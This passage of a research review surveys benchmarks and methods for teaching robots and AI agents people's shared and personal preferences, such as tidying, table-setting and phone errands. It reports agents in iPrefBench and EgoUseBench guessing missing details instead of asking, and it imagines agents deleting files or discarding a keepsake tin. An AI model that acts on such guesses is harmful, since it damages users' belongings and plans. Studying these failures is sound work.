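| GPT-5.5 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9 | 56.0 |
| People | 89.6 | 84.4 |

The models lost 10 to 18 points, while people lost about 5. In one wedding scene, GPT-5.5 chose the path that kept the robot farthest from the couple, which took it into the photographer's shot. The model had applied a sensible rule about staying out of the way without working out who else the robot might obstruct.

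The size of this gap is hard to interpret, however, because option A is among the right answers to 86.5% of the questions. By a rough calculation from the published proportions, always choosing only A would score about 71, higher than any of the models. The models evidently did not exploit this pattern, but a test that someone can do well on without looking at the picture is a poor measure of spatial judgement.

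More information about norms did not help the strongest models. Fang and colleagues wrote a document for each kind of robot, on topics such as distance, physical contact and privacy, and let the models consult it. Doubao, a weaker model, rose from 60.3 to 69.2 on behaviour in the generated scenes, while GPT-5.5 went from 72.4 to 72.2. Either GPT-5.5 already knew the norms in the documents, or its errors concerned details that no general document would cover.

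OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so current scores are probably higher, though newer models don't always do better. In RobotEQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

### Hazards that nobody mentions

All the question-and-answer tests give the model some help, because asking whether an instruction is undesirable hints that something may be wrong. The robot wiping the shelf has only been told to clean, and nobody asks it whether the serving dish is at risk. A model could answer that question correctly every time and still knock the dish over, because it never considered the question while working. Similarly, a software agent that would say, if asked, that people don't want their files deleted might still delete a user's files when told to free up disk space.

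A good test would give the agent an ordinary task, put a hazard in its way without mentioning it, and record both whether the agent finished and what it damaged. Both records are necessary because an agent that does nothing will also damage nothing. The same model should also answer direct questions about the same hazards. If it recognises 95% of them when asked but avoids only 60% while working, the difference measures how far its behaviour falls short of its knowledge.

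*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, DeepMind's latest test, which covers a model that plans a robot's work and hands the movements to other software. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The planner makes these decisions during a task, so they are closer to what a household robot has to do.

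The planner itself, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Its developers had chosen both problems in advance. The preference that robots keep clear of people is about as widely shared as a preference can be, and it is much easier to specify than everything in a kitchen that might break.

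### Whose common sense the models learn

Models learn shared preferences from people's writing and photographs, and some groups have produced far more of this material than others. A model may therefore treat one group's norms as if everyone held them, and labels can have the same bias.

The family that keeps kosher shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 95% of the general population think a robot may stack all the clean plates together, but only 5% of people in kosher households do. A majority of three annotators will label the behaviour proper 99% of the time if they come from the general population, but less than 1% of the time if they come from kosher households. In either case all three will agree about 86% of the time, so high agreement between annotators is no evidence that a norm extends beyond the group they come from.

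Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators lack cultural diversity and that the results may reflect the annotators' own boundaries. Most of the team works at Tongji University in Shanghai, and team members did the labelling. Yet the scenes include mosques, temples, churches and weddings, where expectations vary a great deal. The highest-scoring models came from American companies, so some of their disagreement with the annotators could be due to different norms. The scores are inconclusive on this point, because Qwen3-VL, a small Chinese model, came within four points of GPT-5.5, while two other Chinese models did much worse.

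ASIMOV's hospital data cover only injuries in the United States, so they may miss hazards that arise elsewhere, such as the robot vacuum that caught people's hair in Asia. Hardly anyone anywhere wants a machine to pull their hair, but the makers could have known that and still missed the hazard, because they had not allowed for people lying where the robot cleans.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest collecting labels from many places and settings. Rules that get very high agreement everywhere could then serve as a common base, and each community could adapt the rest. This would separate near-universal preferences from group norms much better than a single panel can. They describe it as a large undertaking beyond the scope of their work.

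### From test scores to damage in homes

These tests provide good evidence that models recognise commonly accepted harms, at least when asked. They provide much less evidence about damage to belongings, because hospital reports record a broken dish only if someone got hurt, and RobotEQ's safety category is about people's wellbeing. The standard example of a near-universal preference, that a robot should not break things, is therefore among the less tested.

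The scores also can't be converted into rates of damage, which depend on how often a robot meets hazards. Suppose a robot recognises 92% of the hazards it meets and does some damage whenever it misses one. It will do damage about once every six days in a home where it meets two hazards a day, but about once every six years in a home where it meets two a year. Jindal and colleagues balanced their scenarios across types of injury to include rare ones. This makes the test more thorough, but its mix of hazards is unlike that of any real household.

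A robot also has safeguards beyond the model that plans its actions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier DeepMind system, describes several layers of safety, including separate software for avoiding collisions. That software might stop an arm before it hits the plates, even if the model's plan did not account for them, but it would not stop the arm from carrying the tin to the bin.

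*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the planner, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Estimating how often such malfunctions happen in ordinary homes would require records of how many hours robots worked there and what they broke.

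## Experiments: predicting one person's preferences from examples and habits

ASIMOV and RobotEQ score a model against the answers that most people gave. A robot with perfect scores on both could still put its owner's shirts in the wrong drawer, because people keep their shirts in different places. Many tastes follow a pattern, though, so the robot may not have to ask about each one. For more than ten years, roboticists have built systems that use a few examples of what a person already does to predict where that person wants things.

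### Borrowing from people with similar shelves

Online shops recommend products to a customer by finding other customers with similar histories. Engineers call this collaborative filtering, and Abdo and colleagues applied it to shelves in 2015. In their grocery survey, people answered yes, maybe or no to whether two items belonged on the same shelf, and each person rated about 30 of the 179 pairs. To fill in the rest, the software predicts user *j*'s rating of pair *i* as

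r = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far people in general rate this pair above or below that average, and bⱼ is how far this user's ratings tend to be above or below it. The last term captures finer personal tastes by multiplying three numbers that describe the pair by three that describe the user. The software learns all six from the ratings. For example, it learned that people treat coffee and honey much as they treat tea and sugar.

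To place a new owner in this scheme, the robot needs a few of that owner's ratings. It can ask for them or infer them from the owner's shelves, counting two things on the same shelf as a yes and two things on different shelves as a no. With 20 known ratings per person, the method's F-score was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a system that gave everyone the average answer. Eight questions chosen to cover a range of tastes were about as useful as twelve random ones.

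With 12 known ratings, the personalised predictions were exactly right 65% of the time and the averages 50%. Both predicted yes for no, or no for yes, only about 2.5% of the time. Where people are split, the average answer is "maybe", and personal data mostly turned those maybes into correct definite answers. Relying on the average therefore made the system less useful but hardly more likely to do the opposite of what someone wanted.

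Abdo and colleagues then had 15 people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, removed some of the items, and had the software put them back. With one item missing, the software chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time, compared with 36% for the averages. With ten missing, the error rates were 41% and 54%. Another 15 people did the same task by hand, guessing the preferences of someone they had never met. They misplaced 7% of the items when there were two to place, and about a third when there were ten. A physical robot, returning two items to shelves that held 15 others, predicted the right shelf 82% of the time.

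People's tastes are also not entirely consistent. Someone may want pasta beside the rice and beside the tomato sauce, but not the rice beside the sauce. When 16 people rated every possible pair among 11 items and software arranged the shelves from their ratings, only five accepted the result unchanged. On average, they moved two items. Even if an owner rates every pair, they may not like the resulting arrangement.

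### Forks and plates

Laying a table involves exact positions, rather than a choice between a few containers as with grocery shelves. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) trained a neural network called NeatNet on arrangements that people made in a 3D simulator. They recruited 75 people through social media and used 67 for training and eight for testing. NeatNet compresses a person's example arrangements into a short list of numbers, called the preference vector, and then reconstructs the arrangements from it. The list is too short to record where each object went, so the network has to find traits that affect many objects at once. In a plot of the vectors for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

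In one test, they hid a single item on the table and had the network predict where that person had put it.

| Hidden item | Average position over the training users | NeatNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 15.1 cm off | 1.2 cm off |
| Knife | 13.5 cm off | 1.4 cm off |
| Cup | 11.4 cm off | 5.7 cm off |
| Plate | 1.6 cm off | 2.0 cm off |

For the plate, the average was slightly better than the personalised prediction. Nearly everyone presumably puts the plate in front of the chair, so knowing the person didn't help. People place the fork on the left or right depending on their handedness, and averaging the two can give a position nobody would choose. A shared prior therefore covers some preferences about the same table and misses others.

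The test users also scored complete arrangements from 0 to 10. They gave NeatNet's versions of their own rooms 8.8 on average, and the arrangements they had made themselves 8.5. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to the network smoothing out small slips, such as a knife lying slightly crooked. The sample of eight people is very small, but the result suggests that a robot can follow someone's preferences without copying their example exactly.

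Some systems use shared knowledge for one part of a decision and personal knowledge for another. In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) built a robot that uses common sense to choose the room and collaborative filtering to choose the surface within it. This division is only approximate, because people can also differ over the room. Of the two sampled users in the demonstration, one wanted a mug on the kitchen counter and the other on the living-room table.

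### From shirts and socks to a rule

Both of these methods need data from many other people. Language models largely removed that need because they have already learned a lot about how people sort things. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a user gave a few examples of where clothes belonged: the drawer for yellow shirts and white socks, and the closet for black or dark purple shirts. A version of GPT-3 summarised these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. It then applied the rule to items the user had never mentioned, assigning black socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer.

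The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. In each scenario, they gave two example placements for every container and asked for two new ones. They also varied the sorting principle. One imaginary user separated plastic from metal, another separated winter from summer clothes, and another kept shirts apart from everything else.

| What the language model had to go on | Unseen objects placed correctly |
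|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The user's examples, summarised by the model | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The first row shows how well a shared prior does alone. The scenarios had three or four containers on average, so guessing would have scored roughly 30%, and common sense improved on that by only about 15 points. The placements were sensible, as Wu and colleagues note, but they did not match the particular user. A stronger model would probably not do much better without the examples, because a black sock doesn't reveal whether its owner sorts by colour or by type of clothing.

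The gap is partly due to the test's design. Wu and colleagues deliberately varied the preferences in their scenarios, whereas in real homes many people presumably sort clothes in one of two or three ordinary ways. The 45.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often common sense would fail in an average bedroom. The jump to 91.2% is more informative because it shows how much a system can learn from a handful of examples when a person does follow a rule.

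On a physical robot, the system put away 85.0% of the objects across eight setups, each with ten objects and attempted three times. The errors came from perception and movement, not from predicting the user's preferences. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the classifier recognised 95.5% of those, and the arm completed 96.2% of its movements. The language model chose the right container and the right way of putting the object there for every object that the camera found.

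The rule also made recognition easier. A robot that only has to tell light clothes from dark ones does not need to identify a shirt as beige linen. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time when it chose from the rule's broad categories, compared with 52.3% when it chose from the names of all the objects in the tests.

### Ten people and a questionnaire

A new owner may not have given any examples yet, so researchers have also tried to predict preferences from the owner's traits. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, a successor to the majority-vote test, Zhang, Che and colleagues (September 2026) had 20 people answer a 78-item questionnaire. Forty-four items measured personality, and the others covered background, experience with robots, trust in robots, independence and empathy. The researchers kept the ten people whose answers differed most. Each of the ten then looked at the same 1,800 scenes and chose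 from five options per scene the actions they would like a robot to take.

The ten participants often wanted different things, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences about robots' actions are highly individual. But the participants were selected for their differences, so if the questionnaire measures something relevant, they will disagree more than ten people chosen at random. The researchers had also filtered out socially unreasonable actions, so participants disagreed about which of five acceptable options they liked best in each scene. Few of these disagreements would leave anyone with a loss.

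Pairs of people with similar levels of trust in robots tended to agree more in their choices, but pairs with similar levels of extraversion tended to agree less. With only ten people, either pattern could be due to chance.

Eighteen openly available models then predicted each person's choices, with and without that person's profile. The main score averages two measures: how closely the model's selection matched the person's, and how often the two had at least one action in common. In the headline results, adding the "best profile" produced gains of 2 to 17 points. To find it, Zhang and colleagues tried nine single traits and the complete profile for each combination of person and model, and reported whichever of the ten scored highest. A robot in someone's home could not select a profile this way, because it would already need to know the person's choices to find out which trait predicts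 them best. Taking the highest of ten scores also inflates the gain, since some of the ten do well by luck.

The paper's appendix gives the scores for the complete profile, which involves no such selection. The table shows simple averages over the ten people for four of the models.

| Model | No profile | Complete profile | Best profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.4 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
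| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |

Selection accounted for little of the gain in the first two models, but for about half of it in Qwen2.5-VL and most of it in InternVL3.5-4B. The gain also varied between participants. With the complete profile, Qwen3.5-27B improved by more than 18 points for one participant and by less than half a point for another.

The large gains may not come from knowing the person, either. For one participant, Qwen3.5-4B scored 63 with no profile and about 84 with any single trait, whether openness, neuroticism or trust in robots. If the model had been using what it learned about the person, some traits should have helped more than others. The gains may instead come from models selecting more actions when they have a profile. In a worked example from the paper, most models chose one action without the profile and three with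 it. Selecting more actions can raise the score. People picked 2.24 of the five actions on average, so by a rough calculation a model that always picked all five would score between 77 and 81. The best model in the study, with its best profiles, scored 74.8. Giving each model another participant's profile would test this explanation, because any gain that remained could not come from knowing the person.

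Past choices seem more useful than traits for predicting a person's preferences. Zhang and colleagues had another language model compare each person's choices in 100 scenes with the predicted ones and write advice on how to predict that person better. With this advice, the five models they tried scored 1 to 9 points higher on 850 new scenes than with the best profile.

### A thousand simulated people

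Software assistants have the same difficulty with a new user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on assistants that offer reminders, suggestions and other help without being asked. They had language models play 1,000 invented people through a week of activities and react to an assistant's offers. This produced about 100,000 training examples without any real user's data. Each example recorded which of five dimensions mattered at that moment: timing, priorities between tasks, how much the assistant may do without permission, communication style, and adaptation to the setting.

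Every new user starts with the same small model, trained on these examples. The model then adapts on the user's device. When the user rejects an offer or rates it badly, the software adjusts the model's internal signals along the relevant dimension, and it increases the adjustment if similar complaints follow.

In one study, 34 participants each read ten everyday situations and compared two replies to each, one from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary baseline. They preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons. But they knew nothing about the invented people behind the personalised replies, and chose whichever reply seemed more appropriate. The result is therefore better evidence that training on many simulated people produces replies that others like than evidence that the assistant had learned what these 34 participants wanted. Xuan and colleagues treat the figure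 as descriptive.

In their explanations, participants kept raising the same concerns, mainly timing, control and level of detail, but they wanted different things within each. Almost everyone cares about when an assistant interrupts, but one person may want news of a delivery at once and another only after six in the evening. An assistant can learn from population data that timing matters, but not which of these preferences a particular user has.

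Adding more simulated people to the training did not solve this. Going from 10 to 100 brought the largest improvement, and going to 1,000 brought no further gain overall. The researchers suspect that the extra people mostly repeated preferences already in the data. In a second study, each of the same 34 participants used one of three assistants: one that adapted to their own feedback, one that did not, or one that alternated. Those with the adaptive version gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but with about 11 people per group, the difference is only suggestive.

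### Regular tastes and one-off attachments

All of these systems work because a person's preferences are consistent across similar objects and situations. Someone who puts a white shirt in the drawer will probably want a cream one there too, and a person's left-handedness matters at every meal. A system can therefore find the pattern from a few examples and apply it to thousands of objects the person hasn't mentioned.

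No such pattern explains why the owner treasures the grandmother's tin. They treasure it because it was hers, not because it is a tin, is dented or has buttons in it. Hu and colleagues list the emotional value of particular objects under personalised object knowledge, alongside where things go and how people use them. But a robot can't learn all of these the same way, because it can work out where a new shirt goes from other shirts but can't work out what this tin means to its owner from other tins.

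Collaborative filtering would also handle the tin badly, because it relies on other people having rated the same things, and nobody else has an opinion on this tin. For objects that nobody had rated, Abdo and colleagues used the catalogues of online shops to find similar ones. They got no prediction for a torch among the toys, or for bread and candy among the groceries, because the catalogues listed nothing similar enough. This failure is fairly safe, since a robot with no prediction has a reason to ask. The tin is more dangerous because the catalogues list plenty of tins, so the robot would get a definite prediction based on the wrong ones.

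Telling the robot about the tin might not be enough. TidyBot chose the right container for only 91.8% of the objects in the user's own examples, even though the user had already named the container for each one, because it followed its summary instead of the original list. A summary is useful because it leaves out detail, but the missing detail may include an exception. If an owner says that soup tins, tuna tins and biscuit tins go in the recycling and the dented tin stays on the worktop, the summary could be a rule that tins go in the recycling. The classifier would then correctly label the keepsake as a tin, and the robot would put it in the recycling.

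The personalised assistant of Xuan and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its adjustments fade without recent feedback, so that it doesn't follow old habits forever. This works for a preference for brief messages, which the user will express again if it still holds, but an owner may mention a keepsake only once even though it remains just as important. Software agents also need to distinguish general rules from facts about particular items. An assistant can learn "Ask before spending more than $50" from a few corrections and apply it to every purchase, but it should store "keep the folder called misc" word for word, since that concerns only one folder.

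*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that earlier tidying methods generally predict where each object should go, but not whether the robot should place it at all. Its method lets the robot leave an object unplaced if the object is irrelevant to how the user organises the room. A keepsake on the worktop might qualify because it belongs to no category.

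Habits can still indicate how many keepsakes a person is likely to have. An owner whose shelves are full of chipped cups and old programmes probably treasures more of their clutter than one with bare worktops. The robot could raise its estimate of how much that owner treasures, as it would after a complaint about a lost keepsake. It still couldn't tell which objects to save, but it would have good reason to ask the owner.

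### What a misplaced shirt costs

Almost all the mistakes these tests measure are easy to fix, such as a shirt in the wrong drawer or a jar on the wrong shelf. When the owner corrects one, the robot gets another example to learn from. The tests count every mistake equally.

A robot that puts away ten objects a day, and is right as often as TidyBot was in the written test, would misplace about 320 a year. If each misplaced object is a loss of 0.1, on the same invented scale that put a keepsake at 300, the year's mistakes add up to 32, so throwing out one keepsake would do as much harm as more than nine years of misplaced objects. In TidyBot's test, which had 672 unseen objects, throwing out the keepsake would count as one error and lower the score by 0.15 of a percentage point.

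A system's accuracy could therefore rise from 85% to 95% while it did more serious harm, if its few remaining errors included throwing away things it should have kept. The risk depends on both how well the robot predicts and what it is allowed to do with an object. TidyBot also learned how to handle objects, for instance that it should place shirts carefully but could toss socks. Applying the wrong rule to a sock does no damage, but a robot that tosses a china ornament because it resembles the owner's plastic ones could break it beyond repair.

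## Experiments: whether AI systems ask when they need to

An agent that has learned someone's habits may still face choices that those habits don't settle. It can ask the person, but only if it recognises that a detail is missing and that its records don't contain it. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in AI agents that operate a simulated iPhone.

### A phone full of vague requests

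The phone has 26 mock apps for errands such as booking tables, buying groceries and sending money. It belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, played by a language model. The agent receives a log of 3,051 events from Jordan's past and can ask Jordan questions. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some information. For example, when Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant is usual, but not what time Jordan wants to eat or how many people are coming.

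The researchers marked each missing detail as inferable or ask-only. Human reviewers checked that every inferable detail could be worked out from the log and that no ask-only detail could. Where possible, the ask-only answers differed from the app's defaults, so that careless agents would rarely succeed by luck. On average, a task had about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones.

| Model | Whole tasks completed | Actions carried out | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about |
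|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% |

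A task counted as complete only if every action and detail was right. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, carried out 91.6% of the actions but completed fewer than half of the tasks. A typical failure would be booking the right restaurant for the wrong number of people.

Every model did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones, by 25 to 46 percentage points. The main reason is that the agents seldom asked, as the last column shows. Gemini 3.7 Flash sent Jordan only 11 questions in the whole test.

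The agents also got more ask-only details right than they asked about. Kimi K3 got 39% of them right but asked about only 16%. The researchers averaged these two figures differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so some right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

*EgoUseBench* (2026) offers more direct evidence of guessing. It tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On 28 tasks that called for a clarifying question, four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose an item while the request was still ambiguous. The agent had an answer from the user in only three. Developers who looked only at the success rate would see little reason to make these agents ask.

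### How agents end up guessing

Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Well over 80% of each model's failures included at least one mistake about what Jordan wanted. Sometimes the agent never noticed that it had a choice to make. When Jordan asked for a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. One agent booked a car for a ride "with friends", assuming the group had at most four people, and left one person without a seat. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered asking Jordan but then guessed.

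Nearly all of the questions the agents asked were specific and easy to answer, so their difficulty was in deciding to ask.

More knowledge of the user did not help with that decision. When the researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the log, it got 63% of the inferable details right, up from 35% with no history. Its results on ask-only details barely changed, and the share of them it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more history. A long record of someone's habits seems to make a model less likely to ask, even about matters the record does not cover.

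By contrast, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual in tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. No such obstacle would stop a robot from throwing out the grandmother's tin, because the robot can pick it up, the bin has room, and the worktop ends up clear.

### Asking more, and asking too much

Ning and colleagues then added a clarification phase. Before starting a task, the agent had to list any questions the log didn't answer and ask Jordan those questions.

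| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with clarification | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Ask-only details it asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

By a rough calculation from these percentages, Sonnet 5 asked for about 180 more pieces of information over the 130 tasks and completed 19 more tasks, which is more than nine extra requests for each extra success. About 110 of the extra requests were unnecessary, because the answer was in the log, the detail was irrelevant, or the agent had already asked. A smaller share of Qwen's questions were unnecessary, but it also missed more of the necessary ones.

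Under the rule that weighs a question against the expected loss it prevents, nine questions are too many for a dinner booking that Jordan can change, but well worth asking when the task puts an irreplaceable object at risk. The agents did not adjust their questions to the stakes, and the test did not require it, since it counts every wrong detail equally. Even with the clarification phase, Sonnet 5 failed nearly half of the tasks, partly because it still got a quarter of the inferable details wrong.

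*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the stronger models released since. It takes 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks and has simulated users of different ages and backgrounds request each one in their own words. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones. They asked 609 questions in total, only 24% of which were about something the user had left out.

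Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting did not help. Its score on the reworded requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Clarification did improve results in *iPrefBench*, and a difference in instructions may explain why. Sonnet 5 and Qwen had to look for every gap the log left open, whereas GPT-6 Astra could satisfy the requirement with any question.

In about 60% of the cases where rewording lowered the score, the agent had acted wrongly on something the user had told it. Asking more questions would not fix such a mistake. An owner could tell a robot to keep the tin and still lose it, much as TidyBot misplaced some of the objects its user had listed.

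Training an agent to ask may work better than instructing it to. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, which it did for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time. However, the instructions came without any user history, so the agent never had to decide whether it could find the answer in its own records.

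### Personal does not mean ask-only

*iPrefBench* shows that asking is often the wrong way for agents to learn personal preferences, contrary to the simple view. Jordan's choices of restaurant, plane seat and taxi type are all matters of personal taste, and they all leave traces in the log. The agents recovered between 62% and 76% of the inferable details without Jordan's help.

Many of the ask-only details, however, are facts about the user's situation rather than tastes, such as travel dates, the number of guests, and the name of the friend who paid for last night's tickets. Jordan wants a table for three because three people are coming. Almost anyone with two guests would want the same, so the preference is near-universal, but the agent doesn't know how many people are coming.

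| What the agent needs to know | Does it depend on who the person is? | Where the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a dish whole | No | General knowledge |
| Jordan's usual restaurant | Yes | Past bookings |
| The size of tonight's party | No, it depends on the occasion | Only from Jordan |
| Whether a tin untouched for ten years matters | Yes | Only from the owner |

The owner's attachment to the tin is therefore unusual: it is personal and lasting, like a taste for aisle seats, but has left no record. *iPrefBench* contains few preferences like this. Its ask-only details mostly describe the current occasion, although a few are closer to tastes, such as which steak Jordan would accept if the ribeye had sold out. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would ask about an attachment the owner has had for years.

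The numbers of inferable and ask-only details in the test also don't measure how common each is in real life. The researchers chose what to leave out of each request, and where the log gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, they revised the log until the evidence was clear. A real phone holds patchier records, and a home holds even fewer, because nobody records each time an owner looks at a tin the way restaurants record bookings.

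Past behaviour can also mislead agents. Jordan's "usual morning workout" had long been a run but had been a bicycle ride for the past month, and one agent started recording a run. On tasks where Jordan's habits had shifted or the request went against them, the agents got fewer personal details right than overall.

### Simulated users are easy to ask

In *iPrefBench* and *PersonaCUABench*, language models played the users. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of Jordan's replies and judged that 86 were accurate and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Jordan had instructions never to volunteer anything, which makes the test harder than a conversation with a helpful person. But Jordan doesn't get tired of questions or answer carelessly to make them stop, so a test like this can count unnecessary questions without measuring how much they would bother anyone.

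*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating customers, all bringing the same 165 customer-service problems to the same agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were generally more polite and gave more details at the start. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

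Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The study, which had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other participants. An agent tuned to simulated users may therefore ask some groups too many questions or too few.

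Even the people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were playing customers from a script. They had no real flight or belongings at stake, so their patience is only a rough guide to how patient an owner would be at home.

### Three ways to teach a robot about belongings

Hu and colleagues studied the burden that a robot's questions place on people. They furnished a laboratory as a home and asked 18 participants to put away three boxes of five everyday objects each, and to teach a household robot about the objects. The participants wore smart glasses that shared their view with the robot. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell it. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished tidying. In the third, which used the EgoAsk system, it asked while they were tidying. The robot could ask up to three questions about each object.

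After each round, participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more of a burden.

| | Participant decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
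| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly among the three methods (p = 0.546), but with only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The clearest result is that when the robot asked questions, people didn't have to work out what it needed to know. When it asked during tidying, they also didn't have to remember what they had done. The evidence that questions during tidying interrupted people more is weaker, because the difference across all three methods was not significant (p = 0.096).

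Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during tidying as their first choice. Some of them noticed the interruptions but accepted them. One said that a few interruptions were better than worrying afterwards about what the robot had missed. Others preferred to finish the job and then answer somewhere comfortable. The system was also slow at times, and one participant was already handling other objects while it was still asking about the first.

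The whole session took about an hour, and questions that are pleasant for that long may become tiresome after months of living with a robot that asks about household objects. Most participants were undergraduates, and the oldest was 33, so few of them probably had decades of inherited things at home. The objects belonged to the experimenters, and participants only imagined owning them, so they had no real attachment to reveal and nothing to lose if the robot failed to learn about it. Hu and colleagues also did not measure how much the robot learned or whether it was correct.

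### What owners think to mention

The interviews are more useful than the ratings for thinking about keepsakes. One participant had not considered explaining which cups were for which drinks. Another left out whatever seemed self-evident, and realised that a laptop's use and usual place were worth explaining only when the robot asked about it. These people knew that they were meant to be teaching the robot, whereas an owner who just wants a clean kitchen has much less reason to list everything on the worktop that matters.

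A keepsake is especially easy to leave out because its owner has known for years why it is there, and may not think about it until someone is about to throw it away. This is a reason to ask about a particular object when it is about to be thrown away, rather than ask the owner in advance to list anything important. The owner then only has to recognise the object and doesn't have to foresee that it might be thrown away.

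However, EgoAsk asks a question only when it relates to what the owner is doing. It scores each possible question from 0 to 2 on how closely it relates to the owner's current activity, and from 0 to 2 on how useful the answer would be to the robot. It then multiplies the two scores and asks only if the result is above zero. This works well for a mug that someone is drinking from. But a tin that nobody touches has no connection to any activity, so a question about it would normally score zero, however useful the answer might be.

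For keepsakes, it would make more sense for the robot to ask when it is about to throw something away, and to show the owner the object. If the owner is out, the robot could put anything it is unsure about in a box and ask about it all in the evening. In the study, people who were asked afterwards had to work to remember where they had put things and what they had been doing. Recognising a tin doesn't take that effort, so a delay would probably matter less here.

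Questions can also give a false sense of security. One participant could not tell whether the things the robot hadn't asked about were unimportant or had been overlooked. An owner who has answered thirty questions about cups and notebooks might reasonably assume the robot would ask about the tin too.

### How often people want to be consulted

The rankings in Hu and colleagues' study suggest that people differ in how they want to be asked, which is another personal preference an agent can get wrong. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defined 14 such preferences with 31 possible settings. For confirmations, a user may want the agent to check before every action, once for a group of related actions, or never. Each simulated user had one setting and was told to show the preference only through its reactions.

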